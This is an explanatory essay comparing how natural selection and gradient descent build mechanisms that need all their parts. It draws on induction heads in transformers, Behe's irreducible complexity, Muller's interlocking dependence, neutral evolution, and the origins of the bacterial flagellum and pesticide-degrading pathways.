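# How evolution and gradient descent build mechanisms that need all their parts

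## What puzzle do evolved machines and trained networks share?

Natural selection and gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, both work through small changes and without foresight, yet both produce mechanisms whose parts depend on one another. Many bacteria swim by turning a flagellum, a filament with a rotary motor at its base, and a bacterium that lacks any one of several motor proteins cannot swim. In language models, the neural networks that predict and write text, researchers have found a mechanism called the induction head. It continues repeated passages of text and needs two components in different layers of the network.

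The puzzle is how a process that keeps only local improvements can build a mechanism that needs all its parts. The first part seems useless until the last one is in place, so nothing should have preserved it in the meantime. The biochemist Michael Behe concluded that selection could not have built such mechanisms, but biologists reject this. Nobody can draw the same conclusion about gradient descent, because researchers can save copies of a network during training and watch the mechanism form.

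### Mutation, selection and drift

Organisms inherit many of their traits through genes, stretches of DNA whose alternative forms are called alleles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) gives the traditional definition of evolution as any change in the genetic composition of a population. Mutations, which are changes in the DNA, supply new variants. Selection cannot act without variants. In an example from the University of Minnesota's *Mechanisms of Evolution*, it has nothing to act on in a population of beetles that are all green.

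Natural selection occurs when some variants leave more offspring because they suit their environment better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* defines it as differential reproduction due to differential fitness. Fitness is a tendency to survive and reproduce in a given environment, so a well-adapted animal that dies in a rockfall was still fit. Let p be the share of a population that carries a variant and s the variant's advantage in fitness. For small s, as the computer scientist Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, sets out, the share grows at the rate

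dp/dt = s · p · (1 − p).

The variant spreads slowly while it is rare, fastest when half the population carries it, and slowly again near the end.

The phrase "keeps only local improvements" describes selection but not all of evolution, because chance also changes populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces one illustration of this to the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, in which a blindfolded person draws coloured balls from an urn. A large draw will have nearly the same proportions of colours as the urn, but a small draw may not, and over repeated draws the proportions change randomly. In genetic drift, chance likewise helps decide which organisms become parents and which alleles they pass on. Drift is stronger in small populations, and it can spread a variant to every member even if the variant brings no benefit.

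How much selection can achieve depends on whether partial success counts. Arthur borrows Richard Dawkins's example of a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each that opens on one phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10^25 years to open it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time is about ten minutes, even when the letters have to come right in a fixed order. Arthur uses the lock to show how long random variation would take to reach something improbable, not to suggest that evolution aims at a target. Adding more searchers would not shorten the wait by much, since a billion searchers with a billion guesses each could expect to find a phrase of only 12 letters.

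A word puzzle in the same paper adds the condition that every intermediate form has to survive. Changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four steps if any string of letters is allowed. If each stage has to be an English word, it takes five steps, through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, because one letter has to change twice. Some other pairs of words have no such route. A mechanism that needs all its parts looks like a lock that gives no feedback until all 23 letters are right. An explanation has to show either that some intermediate steps earn partial credit or that steps without credit can accumulate.

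### Loss, gradients and transformers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training a language model adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a large body of text. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. In language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred.

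At the outset the weights are random, which is what "random initialisation" means. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its entry:

w → w − η∇L,

where w stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss L, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a random sample of the training data, hence the name stochastic gradient descent. The rule takes account only of the slope at the network's present position. If a small change in some weight would make no difference to the loss, its entry is zero and the weight stays where it is, however valuable it might be in combination with others.

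Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the design in a way that suits studying its parts separately. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each attention layer has several attention heads, which work side by side and move information from some positions in the text to others. Full-sized models also have layers between the attention layers that process each position separately. All the layers communicate through the residual stream, a running record at each position that every layer adds its output to and every later layer can read. The stream does no processing itself, so what a head writes into it affects the predictions only if a later layer, or the final step that turns the record into a prediction, uses it. A head can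 therefore be useless by itself.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. In a text of the form A B … A, it makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token just before it. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that they form during a short stretch early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve.

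### How far the comparison goes

Researchers on both sides have drawn parallels between the two processes. Four of them matter most for mechanisms that need all their parts.

| Evolution | Training | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Loss, with the sign reversed | A measure of success that small changes raise or lower |
| Gene or protein | Subcircuit, one functional part of a circuit | A part with an identifiable job |
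| Knockout of a gene | Ablation, the switching off of a component | A test of what depends on the part |
| Population | Single network | The thing that changes over time |

Fitness and loss are formally close. Arthur writes fitness as F = −L and treats the two as equivalent, and *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) also defines loss as negative fitness. *Evolution is Driven by Natural Autoencoding* (2022) objects that evolution computes no fitness and optimises nothing, and that "what works, works". That description is right, but it weakens the comparison only to a limited extent, because some variants outbreed others whether or not anything calculates by how much. A more practical difference is that developers choose the loss in advance and normally keep it fixed during training, whereas fitness depends on the environment and on other organisms, so a part can gain or lose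 value without changing.

The pairing of genes with subcircuits is the loosest. A gene is a discrete unit that offspring inherit, whereas a subcircuit is a group of weights that a researcher has chosen to treat as a unit, and researchers group the weights differently. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* matches the genotype with all the weights together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare cells with "features", patterns of internal activity that represent a concept, but warn against taking the comparison too literally because the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

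Gene knockouts and network ablations follow the same logic, and Olsson and colleagues use the words "knock out" for switching off an attention head. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened too, while those that prompt the model to name a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. Knockouts and ablations differ in timing. An animal with a knocked-out gene usually grows up without it, and its development may compensate for the loss. A network normally loses the component after training, with no chance to adjust. The damage therefore shows that the trained network relies on the component, but not whether training could have produced a working network without it.

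Evolution and gradient descent differ most in that evolution works on a population and gradient descent on a single network. A population holds many variants at once. Mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and each organism tests one combination of them. Gradient descent calculates a single direction in which to change all the network's weights together, billions of them in a large model, and takes a step in that direction without trying out variants.

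Several authors think that this contrast is too sharp. Arthur argues that selection needs no population, since a single combination lock that keeps its correct letters also accumulates improvements. He counts gradient descent as a case of the same process, but concedes that the gradient biases its variation, whereas mutation is random. He likens this bias to selective breeding. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) argues that selection itself follows the gradient of fitness, and that the habit of calling evolution "gradient-free" comes from one tradition in computing. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) compared the two procedures on a network with 90 weights. One version of the network learned by gradient descent. Others changed by small random mutations, and the experimenters accepted a mutation only if it did not increase the loss. Single runs of the mutating network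 fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and their average came close to it.

The result is sound within limits that matter here. The agreement improves as mutations get smaller, but a single real mutation can have a large effect. The result also describes an average over many runs, and each lineage in nature has only one history. Finally, a mutation can go in any direction, including one that has no immediate benefit, whereas gradient descent moves only in directions where the loss already slopes.

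A single network is less of a single unit than the table suggests, because something like selection can go on among its parts, although the parts do not reproduce. *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, a 2024 paper, studies networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. It treats the possible internal representations of the numbers, which are circles with different frequencies, as competitors, and reports that only three to five of them survive training.

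### Needed, useful or sudden?

People often confuse three questions about interdependent systems: whether the finished system needs every part, whether each earlier stage was useful, and whether the change was sudden. Answering one does not answer the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Knockouts and ablations test whether a system needs a part. They reveal little about how the part originated, because it may have started as an optional improvement and become necessary only when later parts came to rely on it. They can also mislead researchers about what the part does now. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, points out in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of a network, so that switching it off does harm without revealing what the neuron is for. She gives the example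 of neurons in image classifiers that respond almost exclusively to one class of picture, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, even though the neurons look essential.

To learn whether a mechanism's earlier stages were useful, we have to look at its history. In the 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, Saphra grants that stochastic gradient descent is "not literally biological evolution" but argues that a trained network, like an organism, can't be understood without its past. Some features may depend on earlier ones, as a complex eye depends on earlier sensitivity to light, and others may be leftovers with no present function, like the human tailbone. She advises repeating any analysis on copies of the network saved during training. Biologists seldom have such direct records and have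 to reconstruct earlier stages from fossils and living relatives. But companies rarely release these copies of their own models, and researchers even more rarely see more than one training run of a large model.

Biologists once disagreed about how suddenly adaptations arise. After Gregor Mendel's work was rediscovered in 1900, William Bateson and other Mendelians held that a single mutation could produce a major adaptation, while Karl Pearson's school studied continuously varying traits such as height and mostly believed in gradual change. In 1918 R. A. Fisher showed that the two views were compatible, because many discrete genetic factors, each with a small effect, add up to smooth variation in a trait.

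A steady cause can also produce an effect that looks abrupt. By the equation for selection given earlier, a variant with a constant advantage of one per cent needs about 700 generations to rise from one carrier in 10,000 to one in ten, but only about 440 more to reach nine in ten. Someone who measured the population's average would see a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, although the variant had been useful from its first generation. Similarly, a network's parts may have helped all along even if its loss falls steeply, and researchers have to take measurements during the flat stretch to find out whether they did.

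## How can evolution produce a system that needs every part?

Behe made his case in *Darwin's Black Box* (1996). He called a system irreducibly complex if several well-matched parts work together on one basic function and removing any part stops the system from working. His everyday example was a mousetrap, which catches nothing without its spring, hammer or platform. His biological examples were molecular and included the flagellum, the chain of proteins that makes blood clot, and the gates that control traffic between compartments of a cell. Behe accepted that living things share ancestors but concluded that a designer had assembled such systems.

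The argument from irreducible complexity is older than the term. Alan Rogers, in the University of Utah's *Irreducible Complexity*, finds it in the French anatomist Cuvier, who held that a change in any part of an animal requires changes in all the rest. Charles Pritchard applied it to the eye in 1866. He wrote that if one surface of the lens changed by accident, the eye would see no better unless the other surface changed at the same moment in exactly one way out of millions. Rogers attributes Pritchard's confidence to a failure of imagination. He replies that a series of small improvements leads from a simple light-sensitive spot to an eye with a lens, and that evidence from the eye's molecules supports such a history.

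### The premise that fails

Douglas Theobald, a biochemist writing for the Talk.Origins Archive, a website that collects replies to creationist claims, sets out Behe's reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Direct, gradual evolution proceeds only by adding parts, one after another.
2. An irreducibly complex system that lacks a part does not function.
3. Therefore no direct, gradual precursor of such a system could have functioned.

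The second premise is true by definition, but the first is false because evolution also alters and removes parts. Taking parts away from a present system would show biologists what its ancestors were like only if evolution did nothing but add parts. When an ancestor lacked a part, its other parts were different too, and they may have worked without the missing one. So a part that the system needs now may have been optional when it arrived.

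By a "direct" route, Behe meant steady improvement of the original function, with the same mechanism throughout. He allowed for "an indirect, circuitous route", but thought its likelihood "drops precipitously" as a system becomes more complex. He was therefore making a logical claim about direct routes and a separate claim about the probability of indirect ones. Rogers points out that Behe gave no evidence for the claim about probability. William Dembski, another advocate of intelligent design, seems to have given up part of the logical claim. In 2004 he allowed, in a sentence Theobald quotes, that such a system might arise from parts that "initially were dispensable but eventually become indispensable".

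### Muller's account

Nearly eighty years before Behe's book, the geneticist Hermann Muller explained how dispensable parts become indispensable. *Genetic Variability, Twin Hybrids and Constant Hybrids* (Muller, 1918) describes fruit flies that carry lethal factors, gene variants that kill any fly with two copies. In a "balanced" stock, the two chromosomes of a pair carry different lethal factors. Only offspring with one copy of each factor survive, so the stock breeds true even though every fly in it is a hybrid.

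In the paper, Muller asked why lethal mutations are so common. Each new mutation, he reasoned, had to be useful in an organism that earlier mutations had already shaped. Thousands of mutations gradually built up "a complicated machine" that depended on the "interlocking action" of many parts. Many of these parts were at first "merely an asset", but became necessary because other necessary parts later changed in ways that relied on them. Losing any one of them, or even changing it slightly, was then very likely to wreck the whole machine, so Muller expected most mutations to be lethal or at least harmful.

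Muller returned to the subject in a 1939 paper on whether evolution can reverse itself, which Theobald quotes for the Talk.Origins Archive. He wrote that a mutation gives rise to a new structure or process, which becomes established "with or without the aid of selection". Later mutations persist only if they work with the genes already present, and some of them will happen to depend on the new structure or process. As these dependent mutations accumulate, the organism can no longer lose it "with impunity". The new process may also have come to depend on many other genes, and very little on the one that started it.

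His example was the process that forms gill slits in vertebrate embryos. Mammals have no gills, but they still need the process because the parathyroid gland now develops from it. Muller thought that similar glands might have evolved from other tissue if the gill slits had not been there, so the gland's dependence on them is an accident of history. He suspected something similar in whales, which keep a rudiment of the bones that once supported hind limbs, though he admitted that nobody knew what else in the whale's development relied on it.

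In his 1918 paper, Muller assumed that each mutation had "survival value" when it appeared. By his 1939 paper, he thought that a new feature could become established without it. Theobald writes that Muller made the point that selection was unnecessary fifty years before biologists recognised the importance of neutral evolution. That would date the point to around 1918, but the supporting passage is from 1939.

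### Add a part, then make it necessary

Theobald condenses Muller's account into two steps, "add a part" and "make it necessary", and illustrates them with a bridge. Three square stones in a row fill a gap so that people can walk across. Somebody lays a long flat stone on top of all three. This may or may not improve the bridge, but it would still work if the flat stone were removed. Then somebody takes out the middle stone. The flat stone now spans the space between the two outer ones, and removing any of the three remaining stones would break the bridge.

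People could cross the bridge at every stage, yet no earlier stage was the final bridge with a piece missing. The two outer stones would have been useless without the flat one, but the bridge never took that form. At one stage it had four stones, one more than the final bridge. The middle stone was scaffolding, a part that makes a structure possible and later disappears.

Theobald does not mention that the first three stones in his bridge already needed one another, since no one could have crossed with one missing. The example therefore shows how a new part becomes necessary, but not how parts first came to depend on one another.

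Chris Ho-Stuart gives a molecular version in the Talk.Origins Archive's *Irreducible Complexity as an Evolutionary Prediction* (2006), simplified from the work of the cell biologist Kenneth Miller. It starts with two proteins in the blood. One of them forms clots, but only after the other, a protease, has clipped away the covering over its sticky middle section. Contact with damaged tissue switches the protease on. The later steps run as follows:

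1. An error in copying DNA duplicates the gene for the protease. Both genes make the same protein, so clotting works as before.
2. Small mutations make the two proteases slightly different. Either of them, A or B, would be enough.
3. A gains the ability to switch B on. Damaged tissue still activates both, but B now gets an extra push and the blood clots faster, which selection can favour.
4. Because A activates B, mutations can weaken B's own response to damaged tissue without doing harm. Once that response has gone, blood clots only if A, B and the clotting protein are all present.

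The animal's blood clots at every stage, and the third protein goes from redundant to helpful to essential. Like the bridge, the scheme shows only that such a route is possible. Ho-Stuart adds that Miller's fuller account includes living animals whose clotting systems resemble the intermediate stages, which shows that animals can live with simpler versions.

### Did Muller predict Behe's systems?

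Theobald holds that Muller "predicted, described, and explained" the systems that Behe later called impossible. Ho-Stuart writes that Muller's definition of "interlocking complexity" is "exactly the same" as Behe's definition of irreducible complexity. On this reading, a leading geneticist had expected evolution to produce the systems that Behe later presented as a refutation of it.

The mathematician Peter Nyikos objected to this in a newsgroup thread, *Predictions "by evolutionary theory"?* (2011). He argued that Muller was explaining why so many mutations kill flies, and that Muller's "machine" was an organism or one of its larger systems, not a molecular device such as the flagellum. He also denied that Muller ever hinted that all the parts have to be present. Another participant answered that Behe's definition does not mention molecules and so could apply to something larger. Nyikos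 replied that the definition refers to "the basic function" of a system, and that an organism has no single function.

Nyikos is mostly right about Muller's 1918 passage. It contains no definition, and the phrase in it is "interlocking action", so "interlocking complexity" is a later label. The passage is about the whole set of inherited factors in an animal, with the reproductive system as an example of something easily upset. Nyikos is also right that nobody in 1918 knew what genes were made of or what a flagellar motor looked like. But he goes too far in saying that Muller never hinted that every part might be needed. Muller wrote that the loss of "any one of these parts" was "very likely" to be fatal, which is close to Behe's definition but weaker, because Behe's allows no exceptions.

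Muller described a process by which parts that arrive one at a time come to need one another. The process does not depend on whether the parts are organs, genes or proteins, so it bears on Behe's argument even though Muller did not predict molecular machines.

### Dependence without benefit

In Muller's paper of 1918 every addition helps. Arlin Stoltzfus proposed in *On the Possibility of Constructive Neutral Evolution* (1999) that dependence can also grow when no step helps. Take a protein A that does some job in the cell by itself:

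1. **Spare capacity.** By chance, another protein, B, begins to stick to A. A does not need the contact, which could vanish again without any effect.
2. **A tolerated defect.** A mutation damages A so that it can no longer work alone. In an ordinary cell selection would remove this mutation. Here B happens to hold A in its working shape, so the damage makes no difference.
3. **Dependence.** The damaged version of A spreads through the population by drift. From then on, any organism that loses B also loses A's function, and selection starts to preserve B.

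The cell now needs two proteins to do a job that one used to do alone. Selection never favoured this change and only began to preserve the second protein once the cell depended on it.

A short calculation shows that such steps need not be rare. Suppose that a population contains N copies of the gene for A, and that each copy has a chance u per generation of acquiring a harmless defect of this kind. Then N · u defective copies arise in each generation. If selection is indifferent, every copy has the same chance, 1/N, of being the one from which all later copies descend. Neutral defects therefore take over the population at the rate

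N · u × 1/N = u,

and the size of the population cancels out. Unlike the letters of a combination lock that gives no feedback, neutral steps can accumulate one at a time, because each leaves behind an organism that works as well as its parent.

The calculation assumes that neither the defect nor the extra protein reduces fitness. If they reduce it slightly, drift can still outweigh selection against them, but only when the reduction is less than roughly one over the population size. That condition is harder to meet in the very large populations that many bacteria form.

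The process also tends toward dependence, because there are many more ways to break a protein than to repair it. Even if mutation broke and repaired each site in A equally often, A would be unlikely to regain its independence. Suppose A can work alone only if ten sites are all intact. While B covers for every defect, each site will be intact half the time in the long run, and all ten will be intact together only one time in 1,024. *Irremediable Complexity?*, a 2010 article by Michael Gray and colleagues, describes this kind of ratchet, and its title plays on Behe's phrase "irreducible complexity".

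RNA editing is one of the cases that prompted the theory. Cells copy their genes into RNA and build proteins from the copies. Kinetoplastids are a group of single-celled organisms that includes the parasite that causes sleeping sickness. In their mitochondria, the copies are unreadable until an apparatus of proteins and small guide molecules has inserted thousands of letters and deleted hundreds. In some lineages the apparatus contains more than 70 proteins. Most organisms don't need one because their DNA already has the right letters.

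A modest ability to edit may have evolved before the genome was badly damaged. Cells that could edit would have survived errors in their DNA, so the errors could accumulate until the cells could not live without editing. If the damage had come first, it would have killed the cells before this apparatus could evolve to repair it. The editing-first order fits the facts, but nobody has observed it. Some biologists, including Eugene Koonin, want neutral explanations to be the default, with an account based on benefits accepted only where it explains the particular case better. Others expect most complex systems to have a mixed history of neutral and useful changes.

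### Rebuilding an ancient ring

The best test is to recreate the ancestral parts and see what they can do. Gregory Finnigan and colleagues did this in *Evolution of Increased Complexity in a Molecular Machine* (2012). They studied the V-ATPase, a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells. The pump includes a ring of six protein units in the membrane. The ring contains two kinds of protein in animals and most other complex organisms, but three in fungi, called Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16. Yeast needs all three for a working pump. The three proteins are related, and Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated in an ancestor of the fungi hundreds of millions of years ago.

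The researchers compared the sequences of the modern proteins and inferred the most probable sequences of their ancestors. They made genes for these ancestral proteins, put them into yeast from which they had deleted the modern versions, and checked whether the yeast grew under conditions in which it needs the pump. The ancestral protein whose gene later duplicated to produce Vma3 and Vma11 could replace either one or both together. The ancestral form of Vma16 could replace Vma16. Yeast without any of the three modern proteins grew with just these two ancestral ones.

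After the duplication, the early form of Vma3 could do the work of Vma3 but not of Vma11, and the early form of Vma11 could not do the work of Vma3. The old protein could attach to its neighbours in several positions around the ring. Each copy had lost a different one of the surfaces needed for this, so both copies were needed to fill every position. Introducing a single historical mutation from each line into the old protein was enough to reproduce the split.

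The fungal ring thus gained a third indispensable part because two copies of a protein each lost an ability that the other kept, without either needing a new one. The experiment goes further than the schemes for bridges and blood clotting because it identifies particular mutations and shows what they do in living cells. However, the ancestral sequences are statistical estimates, and a laboratory growth test could miss a slight advantage of the three-part ring, so the experiment cannot prove that drift alone spread the mutations. Another limit is that it begins with a working ring that already contained two kinds of part.

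### Behe's reply and what it concedes

Behe had answered the Muller argument before that experiment. The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr had used it against him in a 1996 review. In Orr's version, part A does a job badly, part B is added and helps, and A later changes so that it cannot work without B. Orr gave the example of lungs, which were useful but not essential to the first animals that had them and became essential once their descendants lived on land. Behe (2001), in *Reply to My Critics*, objected that lungs and limbs do not form a single system. An animal that loses a leg can still breathe, whereas a mousetrap that loses its spring stops working at once. This is a fair objection to Orr's example, but his argument applies just as well to two proteins.

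Behe agreed that a protein with weak activity might gain a helper that stabilises it, and that later mutations might leave it unable to work without the helper. He admitted that his 1996 definition did not separate such cases from the ones he had in mind, in which the mechanism itself requires several parts, as a lever requires a fulcrum. He proposed adding the word "necessarily", so that an irreducibly complex system would be one "necessarily composed" of several parts.

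The word rescues the definition but makes irreducible complexity harder to establish. Under the old wording, an experimenter could show it by removing parts one at a time. Now they must also show that no simpler arrangement could work by the same mechanism, which a knockout cannot do. The fungal ring, for example, fails if any one of its three proteins is removed, but it no longer qualifies because a ring with two kinds does the same job.

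Behe's own evidence on blood clotting has this difficulty. The biochemist Russell Doolittle had argued that clotting does not need all its parts, because mice that lacked both fibrinogen, the raw material of clots, and plasminogen, which helps to clear clots away, were practically normal. Behe checked the original study and correctly found that Doolittle had misread it. The mice could not form clots, they bled, and the females died in pregnancy. Behe took this as confirmation that clotting is irreducibly complex, but by his amended definition it shows only that mice need fibrinogen now.

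The amendment also narrows Behe's main example. He argued that a flagellum necessarily has three parts: a paddle, a rotor and a motor. Elsewhere in the same article, he said it requires about forty gene products. Even if the mechanism requires the three functional parts, it does not follow that it requires forty proteins. Many of these could have become indispensable in the way Orr described.

Behe also conceded an "asymmetry" between his definition, which concerns removing parts from a working system, and the task of evolution, which is to bring parts together. He hoped to repair this defect in later work. His critics make a similar complaint. Ho-Stuart says that Behe neglects the gradual modification of parts, which accounts for most of evolution, and Rogers concludes that even if some organs could not have evolved by small useful steps, we could not identify them by removing their parts.

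The two sides also disagreed about what an experiment would have to show. Miller had proposed an "acid test" in which biologists destroy a system of several parts and see whether evolution can replace it. He thought Barry Hall's work on the gut bacterium *E. coli* had passed. Hall deleted the gene for an enzyme that digests the sugar lactose, and the bacteria evolved a substitute from another enzyme. Behe pointed out that Hall had removed only one part, that the substitute could already digest a little lactose, and that Hall had to add a chemical to the growth medium so that the cells would let the sugar in. These are good reasons to deny that the bacteria built a new system, but they do not support Behe's view that the result favours design, because an experiment that removes one part can at most show evolution replacing one part.

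Behe's remaining objection is about how such a system starts. Orr's scenario needs a part A that already does the job, however poorly, and Behe insists that no single component of a flagellum can swim even badly. The critics answer that the early components need not have been for swimming. Rogers mentions bacteria that use a subset of flagellar proteins as a syringe to inject toxins into host cells. If parts can come from other uses in this way, a system that needs several of them at once could have evolved without all of them appearing from nothing.

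## What do co-option and scaffolding add, and how good is the evidence?

Muller's account explains how a new part becomes necessary to a system that already works, but not where the first working version came from. Co-option and scaffolding are two possible answers. In co-option, a part that already had one job remains but takes on another. In scaffolding, a supporting part is later lost, as the middle stone of Theobald's bridge was. A single history can include both if one part changes its job and another disappears.

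The chemist Cairns-Smith, in *Seven Clues to the Origin of Life* (1985), illustrates co-option, which biologists also call exaptation, with a cat's tongue. Fur keeps a cat warm only if the cat can keep it clean, which it does with its tongue. Nobody thinks tongues first evolved for grooming. The tongue still helps the cat eat, so a co-opted part can keep its old function.

The evidence for such histories is strongest when researchers watch the change happen in a laboratory and keep samples of the ancestors. Rebuilt ancestral proteins, like those of the fungal ring, are the next best evidence. Most cases rest only on similarities between living organisms. Similar sequences are good evidence of common ancestry, but they do not by themselves show which form came first or what the ancestor did.

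### An arch and the wall beneath it

Cairns-Smith's example of scaffolding is a stone arch. Nobody can build one by placing its stones one at a time without support, because each side would fall before it met the other. But a builder can build a solid wall one stone at a time and then remove the stones below the curve. The structure stands at every stage because the lower stones support the arch until it is complete.

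Someone who tested the finished arch by pulling out stones would find that it needs every one. The test could not detect the stones that once lay underneath, because they are already gone, so the builder would seem to have put the whole arch in place at once. Behe's first premise, that gradual evolution only adds parts, leads to the same mistake.

Cairns-Smith was writing about the chemistry that all living cells share. Aspartic acid, for example, is one of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins, so virtually every enzyme contains it. Cells also use it to make some of the letters of DNA and RNA. Every other molecule in this central set is just as closely connected to the rest, and he called the result "an arch in many dimensions". He concluded that earlier organisms, with genes made of some other material, had supported the present system until it could work without them. He compared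 the handover to a rope that changes from hemp at one end to sisal at the other without a break, even though no single fibre runs the whole length.

The arch shows that scaffolding could work, but not that it happened. Cairns-Smith asked whether parts could come to depend on one another without earlier pieces that are now missing. They can in Orr's scenario and in the fungal ring, where the parts themselves change and none has to disappear. The interdependence of a cell's chemistry is therefore not evidence of a lost scaffold.

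Another of his reasons was that nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, seemed far too hard to make before life existed. That reason weakened in 2009, when John Sutherland's group made some nucleotides under conditions they considered plausible for the early Earth. Nobody has found a trace of the earlier genetic material.

### The flagellum and the syringe

Rogers answered Behe with the bacterial syringe, which biologists call a type III secretion system. *Salmonella* and the bacteria that cause plague use it to deliver proteins into their hosts' cells. It has a base that spans the bacterium's membranes and a hollow needle that projects from the surface.

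The flagellum contains its own secretion system because most of its filament lies outside the cell. The bacterium exports the filament's proteins through a hollow tube, and they attach at the growing tip. According to *Rooting the tree of life by transition analyses* (2006), eight proteins at the base of the flagellum carry out this export, and the syringe has versions of seven of them. Abby and Rocha (2012), in *The Non-Flagellar Type III Secretion System Evolved from the Bacterial Flagellum*, counted 13 proteins that all or nearly all syringes contain. Nine have clear relatives in the flagellum, and two more have counterparts there with a similar structure and function. Flagella can also export some of the proteins that syringes normally deliver.

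These similarities show that the two machines share an ancestor. They also show that a large subset of flagellar parts can be useful to a cell without making it swim, which disproves the claim that a flagellum with parts missing must be useless. They do not show that the flagellum began as a syringe, and it cannot have done so if the syringe is the younger of the two.

The case for gradual evolution also rests on evidence beyond the syringe. In their 2006 review *From The Origin of Species to the Origin of Bacterial Flagella*, Mark Pallen and Nicholas Matzke drew on relatives of flagellar proteins from several other systems in the cell, including one from the enzyme that makes ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. These relatives show that the proteins were not unique to the flagellum, but they don't show the order in which its parts came together.

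Abby and Rocha tried to determine which machine came first. They searched 1,385 genomes and identified 699 flagella and 222 syringes. Either the flagellum came first, the syringe came first, or both split early from a common ancestor that was neither. A family tree built only from flagella and syringes shows which sequences are closely related, but to find its root, where the tree begins, researchers need a more distant relative from outside both groups. Only one of the shared proteins, an enzyme that helps drive export, had outside relatives similar enough to use.

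The root of the tree was among the flagella, and all the syringes were on one branch. Abby and Rocha then rebuilt the tree 1,000 times from random resamplings of the data, a standard check called bootstrapping. The flagellum came first in 84 per cent of these trees, and in more than 72 per cent when they used a larger set of sequences.

The 84 per cent figure measures how consistently 296 positions in one protein point to the same answer, not the probability that the flagellum is older. Evidence from a single protein can be misleading, but the distribution of the two machines also supports the flagellum being older. Flagella occur in many major groups of bacteria, including some with only one membrane, whereas Abby and Rocha found syringes in just three groups, all with two membranes.

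They reconstruct the change from flagellum to syringe as follows:

1. **Loss of swimming.** A bacterium lost genes that its flagellum needed for movement but kept the export apparatus, which probably went on moving proteins across the inner membrane.
2. **An intermediate.** The system gained some of the parts typical of syringes but had no channel through the outer membrane. Some bacteria that prey on other bacteria still have descendants of this form.
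3. **A channel.** Different lineages acquired a secretin, a ring-shaped protein that forms a channel through the outer membrane. They took it from other cell machinery on at least three occasions.
4. **New hosts.** The syringes diversified, and their outer parts adapted to the cells of animals, plants and other hosts.

Earlier researchers thought the surviving intermediates were the decaying remains of syringes. Abby and Rocha object that the genes for these intermediates have kept the same order and similar sequences in species that separated long ago, which would be odd if the genes did nothing. Their function is unknown.

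The secretin matters most to the argument about irreducible complexity. If experimenters disable it in a present-day syringe, the proteins meant for the host pile up between the bacterium's two membranes. A knockout would therefore show that the syringe needs it, yet the common ancestor of the syringes probably lacked a secretin and seems to have had some other use.

In the best-supported case of co-option here, then, the syringe evolved from the flagellum, while the usual reply to Behe needs the reverse. Evolution turned one machine with many necessary parts into another. How the flagellum itself began is still open. Abby and Rocha suppose that the export apparatus evolved to build flagella, so their account includes no earlier function for it. An older secretion system may have come before both machines, but their tree contains no other descendant of one.

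Similarity can also fail as a guide when a protein has changed so much that it seems to be absent. FliO, the one export protein that the syringe seemed to lack, also appeared to be missing from some flagella, so *Rooting the tree of life by transition analyses* suggested that it might be optional. In *FliO is an evolutionarily conserved yet diversified core component*, Andrianova, Dobbins and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 genomes, using neighbouring genes and protein structure as well as sequence, and found FliO in about 95 per cent of the genomes that encode flagella.

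### A pathway for a new poison

The flagellum is too old for anyone to date its steps closely, but industrial chemistry has provided a more recent case. Pentachlorophenol is a toxic wood preservative and pesticide that people first released into the environment in the 1930s. The soil bacterium *Sphingobium chlorophenolicum* can live on it. Five enzymes break the molecule down:

1. PcpB turns pentachlorophenol into a compound that is even more poisonous.
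2. PcpD converts this compound into a less reactive one before it has left PcpB.
3. PcpC removes two chlorine atoms, one after the other.
4. PcpA breaks open the molecule's ring of carbon atoms.
5. PcpE produces a compound that the cell's ordinary metabolism can use.

The enzymes have different origins. Related bacteria that cannot digest pentachlorophenol also have PcpA and PcpE and use them on similar molecules, according to National Geographic's *Mediocre poison eaters and the imperfection of evolution*. The genes for the other three seem to have come from other bacteria in two separate transfers. PcpC may descend from an enzyme that helps to break down the amino acid tyrosine. In *Evidence for Natural Horizontal Transfer of the pcpB Gene*, Tiirola, Wang and colleagues (2002) examined bacteria from polluted groundwater in Finland. Every relative of *Sphingobium* in the sample carried a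 version of the gene for PcpB, and these versions were at least 98.9 per cent identical, which fits a gene that has recently passed between species.

The pathway works badly, as one might expect if it was assembled recently. PcpB processes about one molecule every 50 seconds, and PcpC slows down when levels of the compound it acts on are high. The enzymes seem to have been good enough to keep but are not yet efficient in their new roles.

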